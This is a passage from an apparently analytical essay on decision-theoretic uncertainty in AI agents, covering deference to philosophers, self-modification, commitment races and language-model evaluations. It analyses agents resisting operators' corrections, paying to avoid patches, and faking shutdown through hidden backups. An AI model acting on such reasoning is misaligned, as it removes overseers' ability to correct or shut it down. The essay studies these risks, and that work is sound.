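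That leaves human judgement. Suppose an agent starts with equal credence in CDT and EDT and asks 100 philosophers, of whom 70 choose CDT. If it assumes that each philosopher is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, each vote for CDT multiplies the odds on CDT by 1.5 and each vote for EDT divides them by 1.5. CDT's lead of 40 votes brings the odds to about 11 million to one in its favour.

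If the agent instead assumes that philosophers are right 40% of the time, the same votes produce the same odds for EDT. If it assumes 50%, it learns nothing. To choose between these figures, it would need philosophers' track record on similar questions with known answers, and there are no such questions. The assumption of independence is also false, because philosophers read one another's work and learn from the same teachers.

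As in the ice-cream example, the agent's designers link what people say to what is true, and if they get the link wrong, more evidence makes the agent more confident in its mistake. Leaving the link out doesn't protect deference either, because an agent that sees no connection between people's opinions and the right theory will stay uncertain but expect their advice to be useless.

Indirect decision theory avoids the question of whether philosophers track some independent truth, but the agent still needs to know how philosophers' present opinions relate to their idealised ones.

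### Standards that no result can check

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that agents must also rely on principles that nobody can justify by pointing to results. Their examples include Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, and the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. On this view, a decision theory is part of the standard for judging what counts as a success or a mistake.

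Such standards are hard to leave to an AI because they help determine which decisions count as catastrophic mistakes, and because no observation clearly shows that one version is more correct than another. Both points also apply to rules for choosing a prior, rules for reasoning about one's own place in the universe, and even standards for what makes a philosophical argument good.

An AI that misdiagnoses infections will prescribe the wrong drugs, and doctors will notice that its patients aren't recovering. An AI with a bad decision theory may take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and leave with $1,000. That amount won't surprise supporters of either EDT or CDT, but supporters of EDT will call the choice a costly error, while supporters of CDT will say the AI got the most it could have.

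Designers can train an AI system by rewarding programs that pass their tests or proofs that pass verification. An AI could do very well on every task with checkable answers, and have no wish to harm anyone, yet still start from a decision theory its operators would reject on reflection. If it then worked out for itself which decision theory is right, its conclusions would depend partly on that starting point.

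An agent's loss of deference is therefore harder to defend for decision theories than for values. A defender can argue that a capable agent will make fewer mistakes about what people want because it can observe much of what they do. To argue the same about decision theories, the defender needs a reason to think that improving at tasks with checkable answers also makes an agent better at choosing the standard for judging them, and people disagree about whether it does.

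### Would capable agents agree?

One position is that decision theories are like values, so intelligent agents need not end up with the same one. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* denies that there is a well-defined fact about which theory is better. People can still argue about the question, as they do about the best programming language, but this is unlike a dispute about the chemical structure of benzene.

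If this is right, an agent's operators should ask whether it will end up with a decision theory they can accept, rather than whether it will find the correct one. They would then have the same reason as with values to worry that the agent will stop deferring to them, because it could reason flawlessly and still settle on a theory they reject. Reflection might even increase the differences between agents, since one that starts with CDT may modify itself differently from one that starts with EDT.

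A second position allows for more agreement and compares decision theories to priors. Suppose one doctor gives infection A a probability of 70% and another gives it 30%. After five independent tests that are each 90% accurate and all indicate A, both doctors are more than 99.99% sure of it. A third doctor who started at 0% is still at 0%. So Bayesian agents whose priors are similar in the right way can come to agree, even if not all Bayesian agents do.

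Decision theories might form groups like these. For example, many agents might conclude that they should cooperate with an exact copy of themselves, while disagreeing about copies they could never affect. Every mind anyone is likely to build may fall into a single group. But nobody has shown how many groups there are, or identified anything that would lead a group's members to agree, as test results do for the doctors. The comparison shows that some convergence is possible, but an operator would want to know more than that before losing the ability to correct an agent.

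Another approach is to have AI do the philosophy before it acts on any decision theory. Wei Dai, who outlined UDT, has long worked on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical questions are and how to make progress on them. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, he discusses whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether AIs' philosophical competence will lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

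Any decision theory people choose now may have a flaw that another agent could exploit, so it seems better to do philosophy first, using computing power to look for such flaws, than to act on a theory that might contain one. But an AI that reasons badly about philosophy could convince itself of a subtly bad theory, possibly while its operators were still waiting for an answer they could check.

A more basic objection is that designers can't specify the computation they want. Factoring a huge number may take a computer years, but everybody knows what a right answer looks like. For Newcomb's problem, people have no procedure that they know would give the right answer. If they had one, they could probably work through it themselves without a superhuman computer. So if designers say their program needs a year of computing to settle the question, people should be suspicious about how the designers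 know its answer will be correct.

This objection is strongest against a program that runs once and gives an answer. It has less force against an AI that argues with people, because they might come to recognise a good argument they couldn't have found, as mathematicians often do with proofs. The two sides disagree partly about whether people can do this as reliably in philosophy, and fifty years of argument over Newcomb's problem is some evidence that they can't.

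*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest post for Forethought, is much more optimistic. It argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect. Bentham's Bulldog would first want strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming. The AIs should also have coherent preferences, be much more intelligent than people, be good at philosophy, not want to lock in their present values, and have a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company.

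The post is about moral questions, but people could apply the same tests to an AI's decision theory, and some would work well. A record of running a company would show whether an AI could plan, although few companies face reliable predictors. To test philosophical ability, Bentham's Bulldog suggests designing benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Both would rely on human judgement, and philosophers who disagree about Newcomb's problem might mark the same answer very differently.

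Bentham's Bulldog also expects that when AIs reach conclusions people resist, people often won't believe them, or will believe them and carry on as before, and treats this as a reason to hand over control. Someone worried about misspecified priors would see it as a reason not to, because from the outside an AI that has found a truth people resist looks much like the one that is sure you want vanilla.

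Bentham's Bulldog proposes that, if there are no moral facts, AIs should act like a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the share of people who would hold it after ideal reflection. A similar parliament could include CDT, EDT and UDT without having to find the one correct theory. It would need a forecast of which theories people would hold after ideal reflection and a rule for combining the votes. The designers of indirect decision theory and meta decision theory have to supply the same two things.

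### What language models favour

Researchers have begun to measure which decision theories existing AI systems favour. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, more capable language models tended to view EDT more favourably. According to the paper, earlier work by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues first established this trend.

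Kundu and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma to test how nine models behave when they learn that another player resembles them. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. CDT recommends defecting against a player whose choice one can't affect. EDT can recommend cooperating if the other player is likely to choose the same way. The researchers gave each model similarity scores ranging from 0% to 100% and sampled its decision ten times at each score.

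When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of samples, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

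The models' written reasoning suggests that most cooperated out of self-interest rather than concern for the other player. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason that it couldn't influence the other player's choice, which is the causal argument for defecting.

Even models that reason evidentially have to make an assumption about what a dissimilar player would do. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. If a model assumes that a player who doesn't match it will defect, cooperating is better once similarity passes 33%. If it assumes that the player will do the opposite of what it does, the threshold is 71%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, although the first was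 much more common. Two models could therefore agree on EDT and still choose differently at 50% similarity.

Some of the behaviour is hard to explain by any decision theory. Three models sometimes cooperated after learning only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the score in terms of differences instead of similarities. The Gemini and Claude models responded to scores that were random noise. These results suggest that a model's apparent decision theory can depend partly on how the problem is worded.

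The trend towards EDT is therefore weak evidence that capable agents will converge, and weaker evidence that they will converge on the truth. More capable models also differ from earlier ones in their training. They may have been trained on more online arguments for taking one box, on the outputs of other models trained on those arguments, or alongside copies of themselves in tasks that reward cooperation. Any of these could produce the same trend even if EDT were wrong.

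The scoring can also mislead. Emery Cooper reviewed the answers on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, and set aside 16 questions that don't cleanly test the model's own view. Cooper judged that EDT, its updateless version and functional decision theory all give the same answer on 13 of the other 17. A preference for one of the other two theories therefore doesn't explain why the model departed from EDT on those 13 questions.

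One of the 13 resembles the case of Susan and the lesion. Some defenders of EDT say that she should smoke, because she can already feel the urge that the lesion causes, so smoking would give her no further evidence that she has it. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking. Critics usually attribute that choice to EDT and object to it, but here it counted as a departure from EDT.

Cooper thinks the 16 questions set aside probably make the model's overall EDT score too low. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1: The Model Card* describes one of them. A programmer named Alice asks her AI assistant whether a learning program she has written will behave as she wants. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that acts more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the question is whether it must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, and the scoring counted this as support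 for CDT. A model could favour EDT and still answer that the assistant has no duty to warn her. But an assistant that acted on this answer would leave Alice unaware that her program had a decision theory for her to correct.

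## Whether a self-modifying agent would keep its uncertainty

An agent that can rewrite its own code can delete its uncertainty without learning anything. For example, an agent with 85% credence in CDT and 15% in EDT could rewrite itself to take one box in every future Newcomb problem. Neither new arguments nor its operators' views would then change its choice in those problems.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a self-modifying agent wouldn't arrive at a satisfactory decision theory by default, though they agree that it would fix many faults in how it makes decisions. The agent has to judge every proposed change by the decision theory it already has, which is the one it might replace. Their argument counters the view, held by some people, that designers needn't worry about decision theory because they could start with a rough one and leave a capable agent to improve it, since such an agent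 will presumably look for faults in how it makes decisions.

### What a CDT agent builds

Suppose a CDT agent knows that someone is about to copy it and make it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If the agent stays as it is, both will defect and get 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. CDT recommends the rewrite because it causes the better result, even though the rewritten agent will no longer use CDT.

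If the chance to rewrite comes an hour after the copying, one agent's rewrite no longer affects the other. The copy has the same chance and reasons in the same way, so either both will rewrite or neither will. But if p is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent does not rewrite itself, and both score 1. The agent's preferences and the game are the same as before, and only the timing of the rewrite has changed.

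Son-of-CDT is the decision procedure that a causal decision theorist would build into its successor. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that this successor treats the moment of its creation as a dividing line. If a predictor examines the successor and then sets up Newcomb's problem, the successor takes one box. If the predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked out what it would build, the successor takes both. Any agents the successor builds, however much later, will keep the same dividing line.

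A CDT agent would see no advantage in building a UDT successor instead, even though that successor would take one box in both cases and win more money. When a predictor has already examined the old code, the CDT agent regards the contents of the box as fixed, so it thinks a UDT successor would leave $1,000 behind each time.

A CDT agent can refuse a patch that would improve its outcomes. Soares and Fallenstein change their computer-virus blackmail problem so that the researcher has stolen the agent's original source code. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay. If agents running that code reliably installed the patch, the researcher would foresee this and leave them alone. But the CDT agent thinks its choice can't affect a forecast based on stolen code. If it is sure that the simulated copy will turn down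 the patch, it expects the virus to arrive whatever it does. It would then lose $100 million by paying and at least $150 million by refusing. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to avoid the patch.

The same limit applies to counterfactual mugging. A commenter on DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) argued that CDT agents would commit in advance to paying the $100, and so would act much like UDT agents. DiGiovanni replied that they would commit only where the commitment influences what others predict. If an agent is asked for $100 after the predictor has already made its forecast, it gains nothing by CDT's standard from becoming the kind of agent that pays.

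### What an EDT agent builds

EDT is also unstable, for similar reasons according to Soares and Fallenstein. In their blackmail problem about a possible scandal, an EDT agent pays once the researcher's request arrives. But beforehand it can see that a policy of paying loses $99.6 million on average, so it would rewrite itself to refuse.

Soares and Fallenstein don't describe the EDT agent's successor in detail, but we can work out how it would differ from Son-of-CDT. An EDT agent treats rewriting itself as evidence about predictions that someone has already made, as long as it hasn't yet seen the results. Once it has seen them, its choice can't give it any further evidence about them. Which predictions the agent takes into account when it rewrites itself depends on what it knows at that time, whereas for a CDT agent it depends on what the rewrite could cause.

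| Situation when the agent rewrites itself | CDT agent's successor | EDT agent's successor |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor will examine the new code | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| A predictor examined the old code, and the agent hasn't seen inside the box | Takes both | Takes one box |
| A predictor examined the old code, and the agent has seen that the box is full | Takes both | Takes both |

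Both successors will cooperate with copies made after the rewrite. Only the EDT agent's successor will also cooperate with a copy that someone made last year and sent beyond its reach.

### Yudkowsky and Cohen on the $9.99 offer

Yudkowsky has remarked that decision theory has multiple "fixpoints". A decision procedure is a fixpoint if an agent using it would choose to keep it. If there were only one, agents that started with different theories might all end up using it. But Yudkowsky thinks a CDT agent would turn itself into a Son-of-CDT agent, not one that uses functional decision theory. He compares this to utility functions, since an AI may become very competent without acquiring everything its designers wanted.

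He defended this view in 2018 against Michael Cohen, who doubted that decision theory deserved so much attention from AI safety researchers. Cohen was more than 99% confident that a superintelligent CDT agent with the right values would secure a good future. It might not stay a CDT agent for long, but Cohen was willing to trust whatever it chose to give power to.

Yudkowsky's answer uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. In his example, the second player follows logical decision theory (LDT), a family that includes UDT and functional decision theory, and is known to refuse anything below $9.99. A CDT agent making the proposal would rather keep one cent than nothing, so it offers $9.99.

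Cohen asked why the CDT agent couldn't replace itself with something unexploitable before any such opponent existed. Yudkowsky replied that the agent wouldn't expect this to help, because it would predict that a future LDT agent would work out what it had done, ignore the attempt and keep demanding $9.99 from its successor. On this view, the agent sees no way to influence that demand through its choice of successor, so it builds one that gives in, and each successor passes the weakness on to the next.

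Cohen doubted that an LDT agent could define which agents counted as the CDT agent's offspring. If the category included every agent created after the first CDT agent, it would include everyone, because human causal decision theorists have already existed. If it left out some kind of agent that LDT agents treat fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind. Yudkowsky held that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would converge on, so an opponent could recognise it. Cohen thought Son-of-CDT could be almost anything, depending on which adversaries the CDT agent expected to meet.

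Linda Linsefors, who also took part, questioned how the LDT agent would know its opponent's history. A successor that could hide its origins, or leave the LDT agent unsure of them, might escape exploitation.

DiGiovanni's later argument gives another reason to doubt the $9.99 demand. An agent facing a firm demand can make a firm commitment of its own instead of giving in. Suppose some proposers will give in to any demand, while others have committed to offering at most $5. Demanding $9.99 gets $9.99 from the first group and nothing from the second, whereas accepting $5 gets $5 from everyone. The higher demand therefore earns more on average only if fewer than about half of proposers have made the commitment.

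Cohen is right that Yudkowsky's argument requires an opponent that can recognise the successor's origins and wants to treat it differently because of them. It is less clear that a CDT agent could always avoid this, since its successor would still regard any forecast made from its ancestor's code as settled. Cohen also replied that the first unbounded superintelligence would prevent rivals from arising, and would have to for the outcome to count as a success. That might protect it from future competitors on Earth, but not from distant agents it could never reach.

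Yudkowsky accepted that a CDT agent might be good enough for a limited job if it thought only about things fairly near in space, time and probability, was not a general superintelligence, and could not modify itself in ways that removed those limits.

### What an uncertain agent would build

An agent that is unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct must also use its current rule to judge its successor. Suppose it uses meta decision theory, with 15% credence in EDT and 85% in CDT, and can fix tonight how it will behave in future Moral Newcomb problems, where a dose of the cure saves one life.

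If the predictor will examine the new code, both theories favour a successor that takes one box. A rewrite to take one box causes the closed box to be full, so it is worth 8.8 more lives than a rewrite to take both, whatever the agent's credences.

If the predictor has already examined the old code, EDT still favours taking one box by 8.8 lives, but CDT favours taking both by one life. Weighted by the agent's credences, these advantages are 1.32 lives for one box and 0.85 for both, so the agent would build a successor that takes one box. With 5% credence in EDT, the figures would be 0.44 and 0.95, and it would build a successor that takes both. In either case, the agent's credences when it rewrote itself would determine how every later version treated predictions based on the old code.

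The agent could leave the question open instead. Suppose it has a probability q of learning which theory is correct before facing a problem based on an old prediction. Learning that EDT is correct would change nothing, because the agent would have taken one box anyway, but learning that CDT is correct would lead it to take both and save one more life. Keeping the question open is therefore worth 0.85q lives per problem. If q is 20%, that is 0.17 lives, and the agent will settle the question tonight if keeping it open would lose more than that.

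Even a small risk of being misled could outweigh the benefit of staying open to new arguments. In the Evidentialist's Wager, 1,000 perfectly correlated agents raise the stakes under EDT to 8,800 lives. If staying open creates a 0.1% risk that a bad argument will convert the agent to CDT when EDT is correct, the expected loss is 1.32 lives. This is more than the agent could gain from staying open even if it were otherwise certain to learn the truth.

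Staying open can also lose lives when predictors will examine the new code. An agent that later became convinced of CDT would take both boxes, and the predictor would probably foresee this and leave the closed box empty. Even if the agent uses CDT to judge the rewrite tonight, each such conversion counts as a loss of 8.8 lives. The probability of conversion is 0.85q, so the expected loss is 7.48q lives per problem.

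An agent that had to use one rule for both kinds of problem would therefore keep its uncertainty only if problems based on old predictions outnumbered the others by more than 8.8 to one. This ratio does not depend on q, which affects the gain and the loss equally. The agent could avoid the difficulty with a more precise rewrite that commits it to one box wherever a predictor will examine its new code, but leaves it uncertain about old predictions. Its operators could then still influence its choices in problems based on old predictions, but no longer in the others.

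The result also depends on which version of meta decision theory the agent uses. MacAskill's Sophie treated her own choice as evidence about which theory was correct. Suppose she is designing a permanent successor to face her problem, and treats the design as the same kind of evidence. The causal version uses her present credences, 51% in EDT and 49% in CDT, and recommends a successor that takes one box. The evidential version uses the credences she would have after building a successor that takes both boxes, 40% in EDT and 60% in CDT, and recommends a successor that takes both.

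If Sophie could pass on weights instead of a fixed choice, the causal version would be content with a successor that weighted EDT and CDT 51 to 49, while the evidential version would prefer 40 to 60. Both successors would have some built-in uncertainty, but they would choose differently, and Sophie's operators would not have set the weights for either.

### The pressure to commit early

Other agents can put an undecided agent at a disadvantage. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents that choose purely by the consequences of their actions, and so give in to credible threats and make threats when they expect others to give in. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver's best response is to swerve. So each driver wants to commit before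 the other does.

Which agent counts as committing first depends on what each knows when it commits, not on clock time. An agent is in the weaker position if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own. More thinking can therefore hurt an agent if it includes working out what the other has committed to.

An agent that postpones its choice of decision theory runs this risk. Suppose it is bargaining over ten doses of the cure, and will get six if it commits first but four if it waits. Waiting loses two lives, while keeping the question open in Moral Newcomb was worth at most 0.85 lives per problem. Waiting would therefore be worthwhile only if the agent expected at least three problems like Moral Newcomb and was certain of learning the answer in time.

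Kokotajlo points out that switching to an updateless theory is like making many commitments at once, so agents under this pressure have a reason to switch early. They also have a reason to learn more before doing anything drastic, but Kokotajlo expects the race to make them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. They might commit while they still understand some relevant issues less well than people do.

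Wei Dai has described a similar dilemma for an agent that lets an early, limited version of itself choose its later policy. The early version may choose terribly if it has too little time to think, but with too much time it may learn facts that weaken its bargaining position. Competing AI developers would each have an incentive to allow less time than they otherwise would.

Early commitment can also be a disaster for everyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that resolve, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. They meet many years later and go to war because their ideas of a fair demand differ slightly and each regards the other as a bully.

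The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. The obvious improvement is for each to drop its demand if it finds that the other's is incompatible. But this would encourage the other to demand more, so each might prefer to keep its commitment unconditional.

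The Center counts changes to an agent's decision theory as commitments. It also thinks attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves, so later AIs might inherit the attitudes of earlier AIs or their builders, even if nobody deliberately locked those attitudes in.

The strength of this pressure is disputed. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) accepts that two sides can destroy each other by committing before they look, but disputes that agents must commit so quickly. If agents can safely wait, an uncertain agent loses much less by staying undecided. Kokotajlo is also unsure that the problem is a big one. However, an agent's belief that others might commit first is enough to put its uncertainty at risk.

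### Changing an agent that is unsure of its values

Uncertainty about values is easier to preserve than uncertainty about decision theories, because the agent has one settled decision theory for judging its options. Yudkowsky's agent, for example, has three equally likely utility functions. If it rewrites itself now to pursue U₁ permanently, it scores 100 if U₁ is correct and 0 otherwise, for an average of 33. If it keeps learning, it expects to identify the correct function 95% of the time, for an average of 95. Unless waiting would greatly lower its score, it has no reason to commit to one function before learning more.

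The agent's operators may still be unable to correct it. The agent wants evidence about which utility function is correct, but it interprets that evidence using its meta-utility function. This includes its starting probabilities and its beliefs about how human behaviour relates to each candidate function. Suppose the programmers realise they got this relation wrong and want to install a new meta-utility function, which would lead the agent to different conclusions from the same evidence.

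The agent judges the proposal by the meta-utility function it already has. It expects to score 95 without the change. With the change, it expects its later self to pursue a target that scores, say, 20 by its present standard. It would therefore give up anything less than 75 points to prevent the change. Yudkowsky argues that an agent will by default resist such a change just as it would resist a change from one fixed utility function to another. It is in the same position as the agent whose programmers wanted to replace U with U*, even though this agent admits that it doesn't know what is valuable.

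Telling the agent about the mistake helps only if its meta-utility function already allows for a mistake of that kind. The agent can then treat the programmers' report as ordinary evidence and take it into account without a rewrite. Otherwise, it may treat the report as a fact about what programmers tend to say.

The designers could forbid the agent to change its own values without human approval. If the agent obeyed, this rule would stop it from deleting its uncertainty, but wouldn't make it welcome changes that people wanted to make. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a strict ban could also backfire. An AI might want to give its successor a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what the AI really cares about. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI would be unable to make it.

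### Whether to trust the successor

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, objects to relying on "Son of X", the agent that an agent X would turn itself into, for two reasons. First, the approach is opaque. Designers have to work out what X would build and then how that new agent would behave, and they probably understand the new agent much less well than they understand X. Second, the approach lacks independent motivation, because anyone with a good reason to like the successor's decision theory would probably describe that theory directly rather than as the son of something else.

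Christiano agreed that this makes successors unsatisfying to think about, but didn't see why it should make X dangerous to build. He asked why, if we trust X's decisions, we shouldn't also trust its decision to replace itself, and suggested that if we don't trust them, we are in trouble anyway. He accepted that starting with a poor decision theory would have some disadvantages, but thought other problems were much more urgent, such as how to get an AI to learn the right thing from limited data.

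Christiano's question is a good reply to someone who trusts X completely, but designers who build in uncertainty usually don't. They may trust an agent to treat infections and run a laboratory while doubting its views on Newcomb's problem, and they rely on being able to correct those views later. They can still step in if the agent prescribes the wrong drug, but they may not be able to if it replaces itself with a successor that has no doubts about decision theory. The $49 million that a CDT agent would pay to avoid a useful patch also suggests that an agent can be sensible about most things and still choose its successor badly.

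In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to prove which properties an agent would pass on. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor. One version of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other version when given the chance. The definition also covers corrigibility, since an AI that trusts people in this sense is content to let them make their own decisions, including a decision to shut it down.

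CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. UDT does better, and Demski and colleagues prove three results about it. The first is about a version that chooses its entire policy in a single calculation. If the outcome depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without the modification would produce the same behaviour. They don't find this result very satisfying, because such an agent makes all its decisions at the start and never has to trust a later one, and no realistic agent could plan everything at once.

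Their other results concern a version that chooses one action at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, then asks again and tells it that this is the second request. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that it pressed red the first time, pressing red is worth $3.50 and pressing green $3. It may therefore press red both times, though it would have earned more by rewriting itself to press green.

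The second result assumes that such failures don't occur. The third requires the agent to reason about its later choices, but relies on several strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one response. The agent must be certain that its later choices will follow the same version of UDT. It must also estimate the value of a later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

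These results don't cover an agent that is unsure which decision theory is correct. If it thinks it may later become convinced of CDT, it can't be certain that its later choices will follow UDT. The theorems also show only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. It might be indifferent, and then a small reduction in the computing power it needs could be enough reason to modify itself. The agent also couldn't rely on experience to learn whether a permanent change was wise because, as Demski and colleagues note, an agent can't observe all the consequences of such a change in any finite time.

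They also doubt that a desirable property will generally persist by itself, because everything that gives the agent a reason to keep the property has to persist too. For uncertainty about decision theories, that includes the rule for weighing the theories. A successor could inherit exactly the same credences, 15% in EDT and 85% in CDT, but if the agent had replaced meta decision theory with My Favourite Theory, the successor would take both boxes whenever CDT recommended it.

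## Ways to make the uncertainty survive learning

Designers who want built-in uncertainty to last could try to make the answer impossible for the agent to learn, or stop the agent from ever becoming sure of it. They could also teach the agent to distrust its own conclusions, or have it keep following the plan that looked best before it learned anything. Most work on these ideas concerns values, but each idea has a counterpart for decision theories.

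### Questions that no evidence can settle

Yudkowsky's agent resisted shutdown because it could stay on and learn which of two functions, U₂ or U₃, was correct. If it believed that no observation could tell them apart, it would have no reason to stay on.

Arbital concludes that this idea removes the reason for deferring. The agent gave shutdown a score of 70 only because it thought people's behaviour depended on which function was correct. If their behaviour does depend on that, the agent can learn which function is correct by watching them.

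Suppose the designers convince the agent that people behave the same way whichever function is correct. Shutdown is then still worth 70 only if that behaviour scores about 70 on both U₂ and U₃. But the agent is more capable than people, so it can probably do at least as well on both functions without knowing which is correct. Its compromise scored only 55 earlier because no outcome was good for both functions, but in this case such an outcome exists.

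People might also behave the same way now but differently once the agent was off. The agent would then want to see what they did. Arbital points out that an agent can fake a shutdown by leaving a hidden backup running elsewhere, and that backup could watch them.

The remaining possibility is that nothing people do is connected to which function is correct, so the agent has no reason to defer to them. Once it decides it can learn nothing more, it marginalises, meaning it averages over the uncertainty it can't resolve. If it is 60% sure of U₂ and 40% sure of U₃, it makes the same choices as an agent given the single function 0.6U₂ + 0.4U₃. It would also resist attempts to change that function.

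With decision theories, designers get this result by default, because nothing the agent observes will favour EDT or CDT unless they tell it what to count as evidence. Take an agent with 15% credence in EDT and 85% in CDT that uses meta decision theory. Both theories use the same values V(O) for outcomes, so it can combine their probabilities and work out the value of an act A by adding up, over every outcome O:

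V(O) × [0.15 × P(O | A) + 0.85 × P(A ⇒ O)]

This is one fixed decision theory with an unusual way of calculating probabilities, much like the one Nozick proposed. An agent using it takes one box in Moral Newcomb, but would take both if the open box held two doses instead of one. No argument will change either choice. If the agent's operators became convinced of CDT and tried to install it, the agent would expect the change to lose 0.47 lives (0.15 × 8.8 − 0.85) in every Moral Newcomb problem where the predictor had already made its forecast, so it would have a reason to stop them.

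Some questions stay open because they are too hard to work out. An AI that follows indirect decision theory might have no way to predict what people would conclude after centuries of thought, short of letting them think for centuries. That gives it a reason to leave them in peace, but not to obey its operators' current instructions, unless their present opinion is a good guide to the final one. In that case, it can study their present opinion instead of obeying them.

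### A minimum credence

Designers could let the agent learn but set a minimum, say 15%, for its credence in each theory. In Moral Newcomb, an agent with 15% credence in EDT expects to save 0.74 more lives by obeying advisers who err 5% of the time than by acting alone. Without the minimum, its credence in EDT might fall to 0.1%, and it would then stop obeying.

The same 15% minimum is too low to protect deference in an agent that is confident in EDT, which obeys these advisers only while it gives CDT at least 32% credence. Designers also can't guarantee 15% to every theory anyone might think of, because at most six theories can each have that much.

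A bigger difficulty is that the minimum keeps the agent unsure about which theory is correct but not about what its operators will say. If they have told it a hundred times that CDT is correct, it still gives EDT 15%, as its designers require, but it knows how they will answer next time. The gain of 0.74 lives depends on the operators probably answering "EDT" if EDT were correct, so an agent that expects to hear "CDT" either way gains nothing by asking.

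The same thing happens with values. If each of Yudkowsky's three candidate functions keeps a probability of at least 15%, the agent can never be more than 70% sure of U₁. At that limit, pursuing U₁ scores 0.7 × 100 = 70. Shutdown also scored 70 earlier, on the assumption that people would pursue the right goal whichever function was correct, and under that assumption a slightly higher minimum would make shutdown the better choice. If the agent has instead watched people long enough to know that they are pursuing the goal that goes with U₁, shutdown scores 70 if U₁ is correct and perhaps nothing otherwise, for an average of 49. Raising the minimum then lowers both averages in the same proportion, so it never makes shutdown the better option.

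The agent would probably regard the minimum as an error anyway. Suppose it is evenly divided between EDT and CDT and is about to run an investigation it expects to be 99.9% accurate. If the result favours CDT, the evidence will justify only 0.1% credence in EDT, and the agent should take both boxes. But the minimum will keep its credence in EDT at 15% and make it take one box, for an expected loss of about 0.99 lives. The agent expects this result half the time, so it expects the minimum to lose about half a life per problem. Deleting the minimum before the investigation looks like an improvement.

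*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski 2024) discusses a general version of this point. In it, an imaginary critic cites work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein on agents that judge possible beliefs by how well they would do by acting on them. Such an agent tends to rate its own beliefs as the best to have. Demski answers that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers as long as she doesn't know exactly what they are.

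A minimum of 15% is easy to write down, so the exception doesn't apply to it. The exception covers people's beliefs about decision theory, and it explains why an uncertain agent would consult people at all. But it stops applying once the agent learns what they believe, because the agent can then adopt whichever of those beliefs it thinks are worth adopting.

### "None of the above"

An agent has good reason to keep some credence in the hypothesis that its designers left the truth off their list of hypotheses, since designers do make such mistakes. But it is hard to say how this should affect the agent's choices, because "none of the above" doesn't assign a number to each outcome the way a utility function such as U₁ does. If the designers fill the gap by scoring every option equally, the hypothesis adds the same amount to each and never affects a choice.

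Designers could instead specify that if every candidate is wrong, handing over control to people is worth 70 and anything else is worth 0. Suppose U₁ is the only candidate left and the agent has a credence of n that it is wrong. Pursuing U₁ scores 100 × (1 − n) and handing over scores 70 either way, so the agent hands over when n is above 30%. Before doing so, the agent could also send its operators an error log so that they could repair the list of candidates. This approach is more promising than setting a minimum credence, because strange evidence can raise n. But evidence that fits U₁ well will lower n, and the 30% threshold depends on scores the designers chose.

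For decision theories, the designers would have to add a similar instruction to ask people, because a theory nobody has thought of makes no recommendation about Newcomb's problem. If the agent asks and its operators tell it about UDT, it must redistribute its credence. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin describe a popular rule for this, reverse Bayesianism, under which the agent keeps the ratio between its credences in the old hypotheses constant. An agent that began with 15% in EDT and 85% in CDT, and gives UDT 40%, would end with 9% in EDT and 51% in CDT.

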